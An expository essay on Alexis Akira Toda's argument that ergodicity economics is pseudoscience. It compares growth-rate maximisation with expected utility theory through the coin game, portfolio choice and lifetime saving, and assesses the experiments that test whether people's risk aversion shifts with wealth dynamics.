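# Alexis Akira Toda's case that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience

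## A repeated bet and two theories of how to judge it

Ergodicity economics (EE) is a research programme on how people decide under uncertainty. The physicist Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute, has developed it with a small group of colleagues in papers since 2009. Its decision theory is that people try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over the long run, and that they are right to. Peters offers this in place of expected utility theory (EUT), the standard account in economics, in which a person weights the usefulness of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.

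In June 2023 Alexis Akira Toda, a mathematical economist at the University of California San Diego, replied in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) that the programme had produced too few testable implications to count as science. Toda repeated the charge in a revision under the same title (Toda, 2024). Whether it is fair depends on how far the two theories really differ, which a single bet can show.

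### The coin game

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) treats the bet as the canonical example of EE. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin, betting all their wealth on each toss. Heads raises that wealth by 50%, and tails cuts it by 40%.

Each toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The mean of those factors is 1.05, so the player gains 5% per round on average. The tosses are independent, so the mean compounds. A player who starts with $100 has an expected wealth of $100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about $13,000, after 100 rounds.

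When a single player tosses the coin many times, about half the tosses come up heads. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, in either order, so the average factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that the player loses an average of about 5% a round approaches one. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the $100 has shrunk to 52 cents, which is the median result for 100 rounds.

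In a conference talk, *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, Collins (2024) simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and played 100 rounds. In line with the arithmetic, 86% of them lost money and the median player ended with $0.52. The simulated mean was $22,303, and it exceeded the exact mean of about $13,150 by chance. A player needs at least 62 heads in 100 tosses to finish above the exact mean, and only about one in a hundred gets them. More than half of the exact mean comes from runs with 71 or more heads, which fewer than one player in 60,000 will throw. Even with 10,000 players, the average therefore depends heavily on whether one or two of them are extremely lucky.

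### What "ergodic" means

The two growth rates come from two ways of averaging. Taking the mean over all the players at a given moment gives plus 5%, and following one player through time gives minus 5%. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time along one path equals its average over all possible paths. Mathematicians often use the word to require more than this, but Peters and Adamou say they mean only the equality.

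The idea comes from the physics of gases. The pressure on the wall of a container is an average over time of molecular impacts, which are too numerous to compute one by one. According to Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Boltzmann and Maxwell avoided this problem in the 1870s by averaging over an imagined collection of copies of the gas. The substitution works because the gas is in equilibrium and its large-scale properties stay constant. A gambler's wealth keeps changing, so there is no reason to expect the same method to work for it.

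The typical player does better if heads adds a fixed $50 and tails removes a fixed $40, regardless of the player's wealth. For someone with $100, the first toss is the same as in the original game, but later tosses differ. The expected gain and a single player's long-run gain are now both $5 a round. In Collins's simulation of this version, the mean after 100 rounds was $602, the median was $600 and 87% of the players were ahead, although more than half had fallen below zero at some point.

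Strictly, wealth is not ergodic in either game, as Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) point out in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, because in both it drifts and spreads without limit. Collins calls the second game ergodic and the first non-ergodic, but that distinction applies to the change in wealth. In the second game, the change is ergodic because it has the same distribution in every round, while in the first its size depends on how much the player has left. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic in the first game, since each round adds 0.405 or subtracts 0.511, with an average of about −0.053, regardless of what came before.

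Peters's group calls wealth dynamics additive when wealth changes by fixed sums, and multiplicative when it changes by fixed proportions of its current level. They use the term "ergodicity transformation" for the function of wealth whose changes are ergodic. It is linear (wealth itself) under additive dynamics and logarithmic under multiplicative dynamics.

### The rule with a free parameter

In EUT a person has a utility function u, which assigns a number to every level of wealth. Faced with an option that leads to wealth w₁ with probability p₁, to w₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the person computes

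E[u(W)] = p₁u(w₁) + p₂u(w₂) + … + pₙu(wₙ)

and chooses the option for which this is largest. If u is a straight line, only the expected sum of money counts, and economists call such a person risk-neutral. If u flattens out as wealth rises, losses weigh more than equal gains and the person is cautious. On the modern reading, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, u need not measure any inner satisfaction. They proved that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions of consistency acts *as if* maximising the expected value of some such function.

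Nothing in that says which function. Economists usually pick one from a family with a single parameter, γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion:

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) if γ ≠ 1, and u(x) = ln x if γ = 1.

A γ of 0 gives a straight line, a γ of 1 gives the logarithm, and higher values describe more caution. (Peters and Adamou write η for the same number.)

In the original coin game, a player with γ = 0 accepts because the expected gain is 5%, while a player with γ = 1 refuses because the expected change in log wealth is −0.053. Players switch from accepting to refusing at a γ of about 0.49. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth (γ = ½) narrowly refuses, because the mean of √1.5 and √0.6 is 0.9997, just below the 1 from not playing. Within this family of utility functions, neither the player's starting wealth nor the number of rounds on offer affects the decision.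 As Collins notes, EUT is consistent with both taking the bet and refusing it, depending on the person.

Peters and Gell-Mann regard this as circular. An economist infers the utility function from a person's choices, puts it into the formula, and gets the same choices back. This seems too quick a dismissal of the theory in general, because a γ estimated from one set of bets does constrain what the same person should do with the next set. But the criticism is fair when a stranger faces the coin game for the first time, since EUT can predict little about what that person will do.

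### The rule without one

EE has no such number to fill in. Its rule is to choose the option with the highest time-average growth rate, which is the rate at which one person's wealth grows per round as the number of rounds tends to infinity. In Peters and Adamou's careful version, the person picks the wealth process that, with a probability approaching one over time, leaves them richer than any other available process would.

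Under exponential growth, dollars gained per unit of time can't be used to compare options, because that quantity rises without limit for every attractive one. Peters and Adamou therefore apply the ergodicity transformation, v, to wealth and define the growth rate as the change in v per unit of time. Since the changes in v are ergodic, their long-run average equals their expected value. Maximising long-run growth then means maximising the expected change in v, which is exactly what an expected utility maximiser with utility function v does.

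Under multiplicative dynamics, a growth maximiser makes the same choices as a person with logarithmic utility, and under additive dynamics, the same choices as a risk-neutral person. The growth maximiser therefore refuses the original coin game but accepts the version with fixed sums, at least if temporarily negative wealth does no harm. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse that version too if any run of tosses could bring ruin, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In EUT, the growth maximiser's switch from logarithmic to risk-neutral choices would look like a change of preferences.

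Peters and Adamou extend the result beyond these two cases. They let wealth move continuously, with a steady drift and random shocks whose size b(x) depends on current wealth x. The matching utility function has a slope proportional to 1/b(x). Shocks of constant size give a straight line. Shocks proportional to wealth give a slope of 1/x, hence the logarithm, and shocks proportional to the square root of wealth give the square-root function. In general, shocks that scale as x^γ give the member of the standard family with that γ. The drift must also satisfy a matching condition, so some wealth processes have no such transformation.

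I find this the most interesting part of the construction, because it gives γ a second meaning.

In EUT, γ describes a person's temperament, whereas in EE it describes how strongly the shocks to their wealth grow as they get richer. Peters and Adamou suggest that a wage earner with no savings may face something close to additive dynamics, while someone with a lot of invested capital faces something closer to multiplicative dynamics. If they are right, the two will show different attitudes to risk even if their characters are identical, and moving a person from one setting to the other should shift the γ that an observer infers from their choices. EUT gives no reason to expect that particular shift, because it treats the utility function as a trait of the person.

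### From Bernoulli to Peters

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm as a utility function to solve a puzzle his cousin Nicolaus had described in 1713. In Nicolaus's lottery, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $1 for heads on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay even $10 for a ticket. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, Daniel held that the value of a risk depends on the utility of the gain to the person who takes it, and that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from the same sum. Gabriel Cramer had already suggested the square root as the utility function, and Daniel thought the two theories remarkably alike.

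The growth argument has a separate origin. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of games over a private but unreliable wire before the bookmakers close. Staking everything on each game maximises the gambler's expected capital but, if the games go on indefinitely, leads to bankruptcy with probability one. Kelly's gambler instead stakes the fraction that maximises the long-run growth rate, a rule now known as the Kelly criterion. This is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of capital. Kelly insisted that the logarithm matters because it is additive over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies, and that this has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He also considered the additive case, in which a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week cannot reinvest his winnings and should maximise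 his expected return. Henry Latané made a similar case for growth to economists in 1959.

Much of EE is therefore already in Kelly. Peters added the vocabulary of ergodicity and a more ambitious reading of the result. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, which appeared in a finance journal in 2011, applied this reading to an investment with expected growth rate μ and volatility σ. The average wealth of infinitely many investors grows at rate μ, while the wealth of a single investor who continues for an infinite time grows at μ − σ²/2. Peters's paper on the St Petersburg lottery, also published in 2011, kept Bernoulli's logarithm but derived it from the passage of time instead of psychology. He and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann then extended the argument to gambles in general. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under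 Uncertainty*, describe the outcome as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification".

Peters called his contribution modest in a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, but the article's abstract makes the sweeping claim, quoted by Toda, that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Some authors have made this mistake. Peters and Gell-Mann cite a 1959 textbook by Herman Chernoff and Lincoln Moses, who advised readers to repeat a game with a favourable expected value many times because their money was bound to increase eventually. The coin game is a counterexample to that claim. The assumption is harder to find in the formula of EUT, which contains no average over time. A player with γ = 1 computes an ordinary expected value of utility and turns the coin game down, just as Peters would.

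## Toda's argument, step by step

Toda starts from Karl Popper's test for science, which a theory passes if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Toda also uses six warning signs from Wikipedia's entry on pseudoscience. The main target is Peters's 2019 article in *Nature Physics*. That article never quite defines the problem it addresses, so Toda takes EE to mean what Peters calls "growth rate optimization" in it. Toda then compares EE with EUT on a standard problem in personal finance.

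### The portfolio problem

An investor divides wealth between a safe asset, which earns a fixed rate r, and a risky one, such as a share fund, with a higher expected return μ and a volatility σ. The investor trades continuously to keep a fraction θ of wealth in the risky asset. If θ is above 1, the investor borrows at the safe rate to buy more shares.

The portfolio's expected return is r + (μ − r)θ, which rises with every extra dollar in shares. But fluctuations lower compound growth, just as they do in the coin game, and here the cost is half the variance of the portfolio. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows at an average rate of

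g(θ) = r + (μ − r)θ − ½σ²θ².

Over T years the investor's actual growth rate scatters around g with a standard deviation of σθ/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T increases. So in the long run g is the growth rate the investor gets, and an EE investor maximises it. The slope of g is (μ − r) − σ²θ, and setting that to zero gives the EE share:

θ = (μ − r)/σ².

An EUT investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at some final date T. With the standard family of utility functions, and wealth whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, expected utility has an exact formula. Toda simplifies it to

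r + (μ − r)θ − ½γσ²θ²,

which is largest at θ = (μ − r)/(γσ²). The date T has dropped out, so this investor would hold the same share for one year or for forty. The only difference from EE is the γ that multiplies the penalty for volatility, and at γ = 1 the two rules coincide. Robert Merton published the EUT solution in 1969.

Suppose shares have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and the safe rate is 2%. Under EE, the fraction of wealth in shares is 0.06/0.04, or 150%, so someone with $100,000 borrows another $50,000 and buys $150,000 of shares. An EUT investor with a γ of 3 buys $50,000 of shares and keeps the other $50,000 at the safe rate. Long-run growth is 6.5% a year for the first investor and 4.5% for the second. The first investor's portfolio is also three times as volatile, and even after a century the standard deviation of its average growth rate is 3 percentage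 points.

In *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, a blog post of May 2025, Peters and Hulme work through the same problem with a safe rate of zero and get the same two formulas, but draw the opposite conclusion from Toda's. They call EUT "a curve-fitting exercise" because nothing in it fixes γ. They also point out that an EUT investor will gamble wealth away unless θ lies in the "small range" between 0 and 2μ/σ². But that range contains the choice of every investor with a γ above ½, meaning everyone more cautious than Cramer's square-root function implies, so it isn't so small.

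### What each rule forbids

Toda concedes that the EE portfolio rule is testable. Researchers could measure μ, r and σ and check whether investors hold the predicted share. They could test EUT by varying the same three numbers in an experiment and checking whether each person's share stays proportional to (μ − r)/σ². They could check only for proportionality, because γ is not directly observable and may differ between people.

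This concession weakens the charge of pseudoscience more than Toda seems to notice. In the example, an investor with 50% in shares fits EUT with a γ of 3, one with 100% fits a γ of 1.5, and one with 25% fits a γ of 6. Any positive holding fits some γ, whereas EE allows only 150%. Testing EUT requires a second observation. If volatility rises to 30%, the investor with a γ of 3 should cut the holding from 50% to 22%. EE requires the same proportional cut, from 150% to 67%. So in this problem, any observation that contradicts EUT in its standard form also contradicts EE, and many observations that fit EUT contradict EE too. EE is therefore the more falsifiable theory by Popper's standard.

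Toda concludes in the abstract that EE has produced no falsifiable implications, but writes in the introduction that "it has so far produced few testable implications and therefore is not falsifiable". That inference doesn't follow. A theory with few testable implications is narrow, but one false implication is enough to refute it. If anything, the portfolio rule looks false as a description of ordinary savers, since few of them borrow an amount equal to half their wealth to buy shares. Their behavior doesn't refute the rule as advice, but the same is true of EUT.

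A result from Peters and Adamou provides a better argument for Toda's conclusion. They prove that for any invertible utility function whose inverse is twice differentiable, there is a wealth process under which maximising that function's expected value is growth-optimal. They infer that an observed utility function "encodes a perceived wealth process". On this reading, the investor with 50% in shares might not contradict EE, because they may believe that the shocks to their wealth grow with the cube of that wealth, which would make a γ of 3 exactly right. If a defender of EE may pick the perceived process after seeing the choice, picking the process has the same effect as choosing γ freely, and very few choices could contradict EE.

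Fixing the wealth process beforehand avoids this problem. Peters and Adamou call their model falsifiable because a change in wealth dynamics should change the utility function that a person appears to have, and an experimenter can impose such a change. That seems a fair defence for laboratory experiments, which several groups have now run, but it is much weaker for real households, whose beliefs about their future wealth are unknown.

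### A life in three periods

Toda's main challenge to EE is to solve a second problem. A person lives through youth, middle age and retirement, numbered 0, 1 and 2. In each period t they have wealth Wₜ, receive an income Yₜ (which may be uncertain), consume an amount Cₜ and put a fraction θₜ of their savings in the risky asset. Youth begins with W₀ = Y₀, and after that

Wₜ₊₁ = [R_f + (Rₜ₊₁ − R_f)θₜ](Wₜ − Cₜ) + Yₜ₊₁.

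Here Rₜ₊₁ and R_f are the factors by which the risky and safe assets multiply money over the period. Whatever the person doesn't consume earns the portfolio's return, and then the next income arrives. According to Toda, any first-year PhD student in economics could formulate this problem, and a competent one could solve it numerically, given a utility function and assumptions about income and returns. The student could then compare the solution with data. Toda wonders what EE has to offer and is "not optimistic".

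The obvious difficulty is explaining consumption. Spending leaves less wealth to grow, so a person who cared only about the growth of their wealth would spend nothing, even in retirement.

As a simple special case, suppose the person starts with $90,000, has no later income, gets logarithmic utility from consumption in each period, and gives the three periods equal weight. The EUT solution is to spend a third ($30,000) in youth, half of the remaining wealth, including investment returns, in middle age, and everything left in retirement, while keeping unspent money in the growth-optimal portfolio. EE could have supplied the portfolio but not the spending plan, which depends on how much the person values consumption at each age, the kind of preference EE was meant to avoid.

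Adding a fixed wage makes the problem worse because it breaks Peters and Adamou's matching condition. When shocks are proportional to wealth, the condition requires the drift to be proportional to wealth too, but a fixed wage adds a constant to the drift. A saver with a salary and a share portfolio therefore has no ergodicity transformation of the kind Peters and Adamou use. The wage would eventually stop mattering if the saver lived forever and wealth kept growing, but Toda's saver retires in period 2.

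Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) had already raised the underlying objection in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. They pointed out that people want to avoid large temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children. They thought a single growth factor was too crude for such choices.

No EE author appears to have published a solution since, and the closest work predates the challenge. In *Microfoundations of Discounting*, Adamou, Berman and colleagues (2019) consider a person who must choose between a smaller payment at an earlier date and a larger one later, both certain. The person takes whichever makes their wealth grow faster. If wealth compounds at rate r and both options tie the person up for the same time, the person follows the textbook rule and discounts the later payment exponentially at rate r. If wealth is instead additive and taking the earlier payment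 frees the person for the next opportunity, the discount factor is 1/(1 + D/H), where H is the wait until the earlier payment and D is the further delay until the later one. This is the hyperbolic form that psychologists often fit to people's choices, with 1/H in place of their free parameter.

When wealth compounds and the early payment also frees the person to move on, patience depends on wealth. Adamou and colleagues give the example of choosing between $1,000 in one year and $2,500 in two, with a safe rate of 3%. Someone who starts with $500 does better with the early payment, which gives a growth rate of about 1.1 a year, against 0.9 for the later one. Someone who starts with $5,500 should wait, because the later payment gives 0.21 against 0.19. The two payments give equal growth at a starting wealth of about $2,277. These predictions are testable, and Adamou and colleagues said they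 planned experiments that could falsify them. But the predictions depend on the modeller's choice of dynamics and time frame, so an experimenter would again have to fix both in advance. The example also differs from Toda's problem, since the payments are certain, there is no portfolio, and consumption appears only as a deduction from income.

Peters and Adamou's textbook, *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*, came out in June 2025, according to the Santa Fe Institute. Its decision axiom, which Abramowitz restates in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025), is that people maximise the time-average growth rate of their capital. The axiom does not specify when they spend it. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Peters and Adamou list the St Petersburg lottery, asset pricing, discounting, inequality, insurance and cooperation among the problems EE addresses, but not lifetime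 consumption and saving. Toda's challenge on this point still stands, although it is evidence that EE is incomplete, not that it is unfalsifiable.

### The six indicators

Toda takes six signs of pseudoscience from Wikipedia: exaggerated or untestable claims, improper collection of evidence, lack of openness to testing by other experts, absence of progress, personalization of issues, and misleading language. The evidence is stronger for some of these signs than for others.

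Toda's charge of exaggeration is the easiest to accept. Peters and Gell-Mann wrote that their concepts "resolve the fundamental problem of decision theory, therefore game theory, and asset pricing", and Toda objects that they gave no concrete application. Abramowitz has since supplied one for game theory, using "capital games" in which the payoffs are sums of money or other capital and each player maximises the growth rate of their own capital. Abramowitz proves that, under suitable conditions, these games have the same equilibria as ordinary games with the ergodicity transformation applied to the payoffs. This translation is useful, but it hardly resolves the fundamental problem of game theory.

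Under improper collection of evidence, Toda mostly complains about citations. Peters's 2019 article relied on a single experiment, which other researchers had criticised. Peters's earlier paper on leverage cited Merton and Paul Samuelson in a sentence about the advantage of maximising growth, although they had attacked the idea. The same paper cited a review article for the claim that a mistaken belief in ergodicity had caused widespread inconsistency in economics, but Toda could find no such statement there. If he is right, this is careless scholarship, but it has little to do with how anyone collected evidence.

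The item on openness is the weakest. Toda counted 34 papers on Peters's website, 22 of them published, and found only three in journals even remotely related to economics: *Decision Analysis*, *Quantitative Finance* and the *Journal of Income Distribution*. But a paper in a physics journal is as open to testing as any other. The *Decision Analysis* article is the one on discounting, and Toda doesn't discuss its predictions. Toda's reference list also includes a 2023 reply to critics that Peters co-wrote, published in *Econ Journal Watch*, an economics journal.

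Toda argues that EE has not progressed and says it seems to add nothing to Kelly's 1956 work. As evidence of delay, Toda quotes Peters and Gell-Mann's promise to go beyond additive and multiplicative dynamics in "a future publication". Peters and Adamou posted that publication in January 2018, five years before Toda's first version. Its result goes beyond Kelly's work, even if one thinks little of it, but Toda's 2024 revision still doesn't cite the paper.

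As evidence of personalization, Toda cites a sentence in which Peters and Gell-Mann accuse the mathematician Karl Menger of doing decision theory "a crucial disservice" with an invalid paper. The accusation is rude, but it is about the paper. Toda's own paper includes a footnote listing the author's doctorate, publication count and editorship, and ends with a complaint about researchers "who lack proper training in the subject matter".

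The paper has received little formal response. On Qeios, the open-review platform that carried the 2024 revision, Shishkin (2024) posted a favourable one-sentence review calling it "well written, short, and to the point". Peters does not seem to have answered Toda directly. Neither his 2025 post with Hulme nor his 2026 revision with Adamou mentions the paper, and no post title on the programme's blog, Ergodicity economics, refers to it up to August 2025.

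### Who assumes ergodicity?

As an example of misleading language, Toda returns to Peters's claim that EUT assumes ergodicity and says in one sentence that it is unclear what this refers to. This is surprisingly brief, because the claim is central to Peters's case against economics. Doctor and colleagues give the full objection.

Doctor and colleagues point out that EUT only ranks probability distributions. A single person may make the choice, and only once, so it involves no average over time or over people. Nobody has to receive the expected utility, and there may be no outcome that yields exactly that amount. The theory makes no assumption about how anything evolves over time, so it can't assume that a process is ergodic. EE does need an ergodic quantity, because it replaces a long-run average with an expected value. They conclude that only Peters's theory makes the assumption he complains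 of.

Peters thinks an expected value needs a physical justification. In his paper on the St Petersburg lottery, he allowed two: many people take independent gambles and share the proceeds, or the expected value equals what one person gets on average over time. Peters and Adamou still apply this test. An insurer with 10,000 separate fire policies passes because its losses will come close to the average, but a household with one house fails because the house either burns down or doesn't.

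Doctor and colleagues reply that every decision under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that never happen, and that the household can weigh them without supposing it will live through them all. This seems decisive as a point about what EUT assumes, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions apply equally to a bet that nobody will ever repeat. Peters can still ask why a person should care about that kind of consistency, but that is a different objection from saying that the theory contains a hidden assumption about time.

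EE also needs more information than EUT to evaluate a one-off bet. Abramowitz, who works within EE, says that whether to accept a single toss in the coin game is indeterminate until someone specifies the decisions that will follow. An EUT player who knows their own wealth and utility function can decide at once.

In a short 2020 reply to Doctor and colleagues, Peters saw little disagreement between their account and his own. That is hard to reconcile with what he has written since. In the 2026 revision, Peters and Adamou write that anyone who follows EUT is certain to end up with less utility in the long run than they started with, unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. Taken literally, this is false, because the investor with a γ of 3 gets richer by 4.5% a year in the long run and gains utility as a result. This investor will, with a probability approaching one,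 fall behind the one who maximises growth, but that is consistent with EUT.

The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox* (2020), doubts that ergodicity explains even the coin game. He attributes the gap between the average player and the typical one to Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. In the coin game, the average of the logarithm is −0.053 per round and the logarithm of the average is +0.049. Farmer is right that the inequality produces the gap, but a single player's results take many rounds to settle near the lower number, so Peters has reason to emphasize time.

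Farmer does give ergodicity a role earlier in the problem, in estimation. A gambler who watches a thousand tosses to learn whether a coin is fair must assume that the casino isn't switching between coins. Anyone who estimates μ and σ from past share prices makes a similar assumption, and both portfolio rules need those estimates.

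## Whether experiments can tell the two theories apart

An experimenter can test EE by fixing the wealth dynamics in advance. EE predicts that the same person will choose as if γ were 0 under additive dynamics and 1 under multiplicative dynamics. If people instead have a fixed utility function, their γ can take any value but should be the same in both settings.

In *The Copenhagen experiment*, a blog post from before the first results came out, Peters gives the example of two gambles. Gamble A multiplies wealth by 0.82 or 1.5 with equal probability, and gamble B by 0.45 or 2.24. B has the higher average gain, 34.5% against 16%. But A compounds at about 11% a round and B at less than 1%, so a growth maximiser takes A. If the same gains and losses are instead fixed sums of money, the growth maximiser takes B.

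Peters wrote that such a switch would falsify EUT and that a failure to switch would falsify EE. Later in the post he retreated from the second claim, saying that a negative result might only mean that attitudes to risk change too slowly, or that people don't care about a game in a laboratory. He thought it quite likely that people would follow logarithmic utility in both settings, because life and evolution are mostly multiplicative. These hedges would have let him keep EE if people had not switched, but they also show that the prediction was risky, since he half expected it to fail.

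### The first two experiments

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested the prediction on volunteers who lay in a brain scanner on two days. Each day, the volunteers started with 1,000 kroner (about $155) and saw nine abstract images, 37 times each. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied the person's wealth by a fixed factor. The volunteers then made 312 choices between gambles, each with two images that were equally likely to apply. They did not see the outcomes. At the end of the day the researchers applied ten randomly chosen outcomes to each person's wealth and paid out the result, up to 2,000 kroner. One volunteer fell asleep and another failed to learn the images, which left 18.

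The most probable γ was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. Everyone's γ rose, by an average of 1.00 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17). But linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in only 25 of the 312 trials. In those trials, the volunteers chose the gamble favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day. A consistently risk-neutral person would never have chosen it. The shift between days is clear, but the additive day's match with a γ of 0 depends heavily on the fitted model, which allows for random errors in choice.

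Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, replaced the images with numbers. They analysed 80 online choices, half additive and half multiplicative, from each of 81 economics students in Brussels. Apart from a few easy checks, the two gambles in each choice had the same expected value, but one was safer. Both gave the same long-run growth under additive dynamics, while the safer one always grew faster under multiplicative dynamics. Randomly chosen students saw a clock counting up beside each choice, but nothing happened if they were slow.

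The clock made no detectable difference to the additive choices. In the multiplicative ones, students who saw it took the safer gamble more often than those who did not (p = 0.00007). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that intuitive decisions come closer to maximising growth. But EE doesn't predict that the clock would have this effect, because a growth maximiser should take the safer multiplicative gamble with or without it. The main test compared hurried and unhurried students within each setting, so it did not directly measure whether γ shifts between settings. Only the six students who finished with the most capital won prizes, which gave everyone a reason to take risks.

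### The 2026 experiment

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test so far. Peters is a co-author, as is Oliver Hulme, who helped design the scanner experiment. Before collecting data, the team committed to a design and an analysis in *Are risk preferences optimal?*, a manuscript registered in 2023.

The researchers recruited 68 people in Copenhagen, who were not supposed to have training in finance, mathematics, psychology or similar subjects. They dropped two who did not meet the entry conditions and eight who had not learned the images well enough. The remaining 58 had an average age of 26.

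Each person completed an additive and a multiplicative session in random order, at least ten minutes apart. In each session they started with 1,000 points and saw nine images about 15 times each. For example, one image in the additive session always added 309.5 points, and one in the multiplicative session always multiplied points by 1.184. They then chose 160 times between two coin-toss gambles, with 2.2 seconds for each choice. The screen showed their current points throughout, and the computer applied the outcome of every choice immediately.

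The team planned to stop collecting data once the Bayes factor passed 10, with at least 50 participants and at most 150. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Stopping as soon as the evidence looks good can produce false positives, but in simulations with no real effect, this rule did so only 1.6% of the time. The final Bayes factor for a rise in γ was above 10⁴³, far above the threshold.

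The group's most probable γ was 0.10 under additive dynamics, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.27, and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.46. Both intervals contain the value that EE predicts. All 58 participants had a higher estimate in the multiplicative session. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes this agreement among participants slightly less impressive. It also narrows the spread of individual shifts, so the average shift looks larger by comparison.

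People still differed from one another. Those who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. A theory that assigns everyone the same γ can't explain this, and Skjold and colleagues accept that a complete account needs personal traits as well as dynamics.

They also concede that the sessions were short, that participants couldn't lose their own money, and that the computer intervened when someone's points went too high or too low. These features might push people's γ away from exactly 0 and 1, so the team also tested the weaker prediction that γ rises. Whether people adapt to any other kind of dynamics remains open.

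### Images, arithmetic and ambiguity

Doctor and colleagues pointed out that volunteers in an early version of the scanner experiment could not work out the probabilities of their final payments. People often avoid gambles with unknown probabilities, and this aversion should be stronger in the multiplicative session because multiplicative growth is harder to judge than additive growth. The researchers would then see γ rise even if nobody's utility function had changed.

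The 2026 design partly meets this objection. Participants could watch what each choice did to their points, and scored about equally well in both sessions on a test of what they had learned. But the test only required them to pick the better of two images, so someone could pass it without knowing whether an image multiplied their points by 1.4 or 1.7. Collins, writing about a 2024 preprint of the study, called the finding "a strong result" but objected that using images instead of numbers still introduced ambiguity.

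Ambiguity explains why γ would rise, but not why it would rise from about 0 to about 1. Ergodicity economics better explains the size of the shift.

### Caps and prizes

Limits on winnings are harder to dismiss because they change which gamble pays best. Suppose a volunteer in the scanner experiment has 1,200 kroner before one last choice between Peters's gambles A and B, and cares only about the expected payment. Without a limit, B pays 1,614 kroner on average and A pays 1,392. If the researchers cap payments at 2,000 kroner, the average for B falls to 1,270. The volunteer now takes A, and an observer who ignores the cap will mistake the choice for caution. The additive day had the same limits, but there the floor of zero was as far below the initial 1,000 kroner as the cap was above it, so the distortion was less one-sided.

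Meder and colleagues also kept wealth between 0 and 5,000 kroner while people were learning the images by discarding sequences that went outside this range. The discarded sequences mostly went above the range on the multiplicative day and below it on the additive day. Skjold and colleagues dropped these limits from the learning phase but still controlled extreme scores during the choices.

Participants' payments ranged from 0 to 5,000 kroner and averaged 500. According to Collins, pay depended on a participant's share of the points within a rolling group of ten. The published range and average fit a pool of 5,000 kroner divided this way.

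Under such a rule, doubling your points doesn't double your money. Suppose one person has 10,000 points and the other nine have 10,000 between them. That person's half of the pool is worth 2,500 kroner. Doubling their points raises the payment to 3,333 kroner, and halving them lowers it to 1,667. An even chance of doubling or halving therefore leaves the expected payment at 2,500 kroner, although it raises expected points by 25%. A person who cares only about expected kroner is indifferent to this gamble, as is someone with logarithmic utility of points.

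For small gambles, this money maximiser appears to have a γ equal to twice their share of the pool, which is 0.2 for someone with an average share of one tenth and 1 for someone with half. Scores can spread much further apart in the multiplicative session, so large shares should be more common there. If the rule applied to each session separately and participants understood it, it could have produced part of the shift in γ without any change in their utility.

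### Which wealth counts

Doctor and colleagues object, more basically, that the researchers applied expected utility theory to each choice separately, as if the participant would receive that gamble's outcome and then stop. In their view, the theory should apply to the final payment, because only that was real money.

According to Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, this would require a volunteer in the scanner experiment to know how many choices were coming and learn the outcome of each, then reason backwards from the last choice through every possible sequence. Lawson thought this would be too much for most supercomputers to compute. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues similarly defended their own choice-by-choice analysis by noting that their students knew neither the upcoming gambles nor their current capital.

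People may still look ahead roughly, and that could be enough to matter. In a paper on whether the Copenhagen experiment really falsified EUT, Goldstein argued that EUT applied over several periods predicts a shift similar to the one EE predicts. For example, suppose someone has logarithmic utility of their final score, has 1,000 points now, and is fairly sure that later rounds will add another 2,000. Under additive dynamics, they treat a 100-point gamble as a small risk to a total of 3,000. An analyst who compares the gamble with their current 1,000 points will infer a γ of about ⅓. Under multiplicative dynamics, later rounds multiply whatever the person has, so a gamble on 10% of current points is also a gamble on 10% of the final score, and the analyst will infer a γ of 1.

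This explanation fits the 2026 results poorly. It would lower the additive estimate to 0.1 only if the person expected later gains of nine times their current points. The effect should also fade as fewer rounds remain. Skjold and colleagues found the same shift in the first and second halves of the choices, which counts against the explanation, although their controls on extreme scores complicate the comparison.

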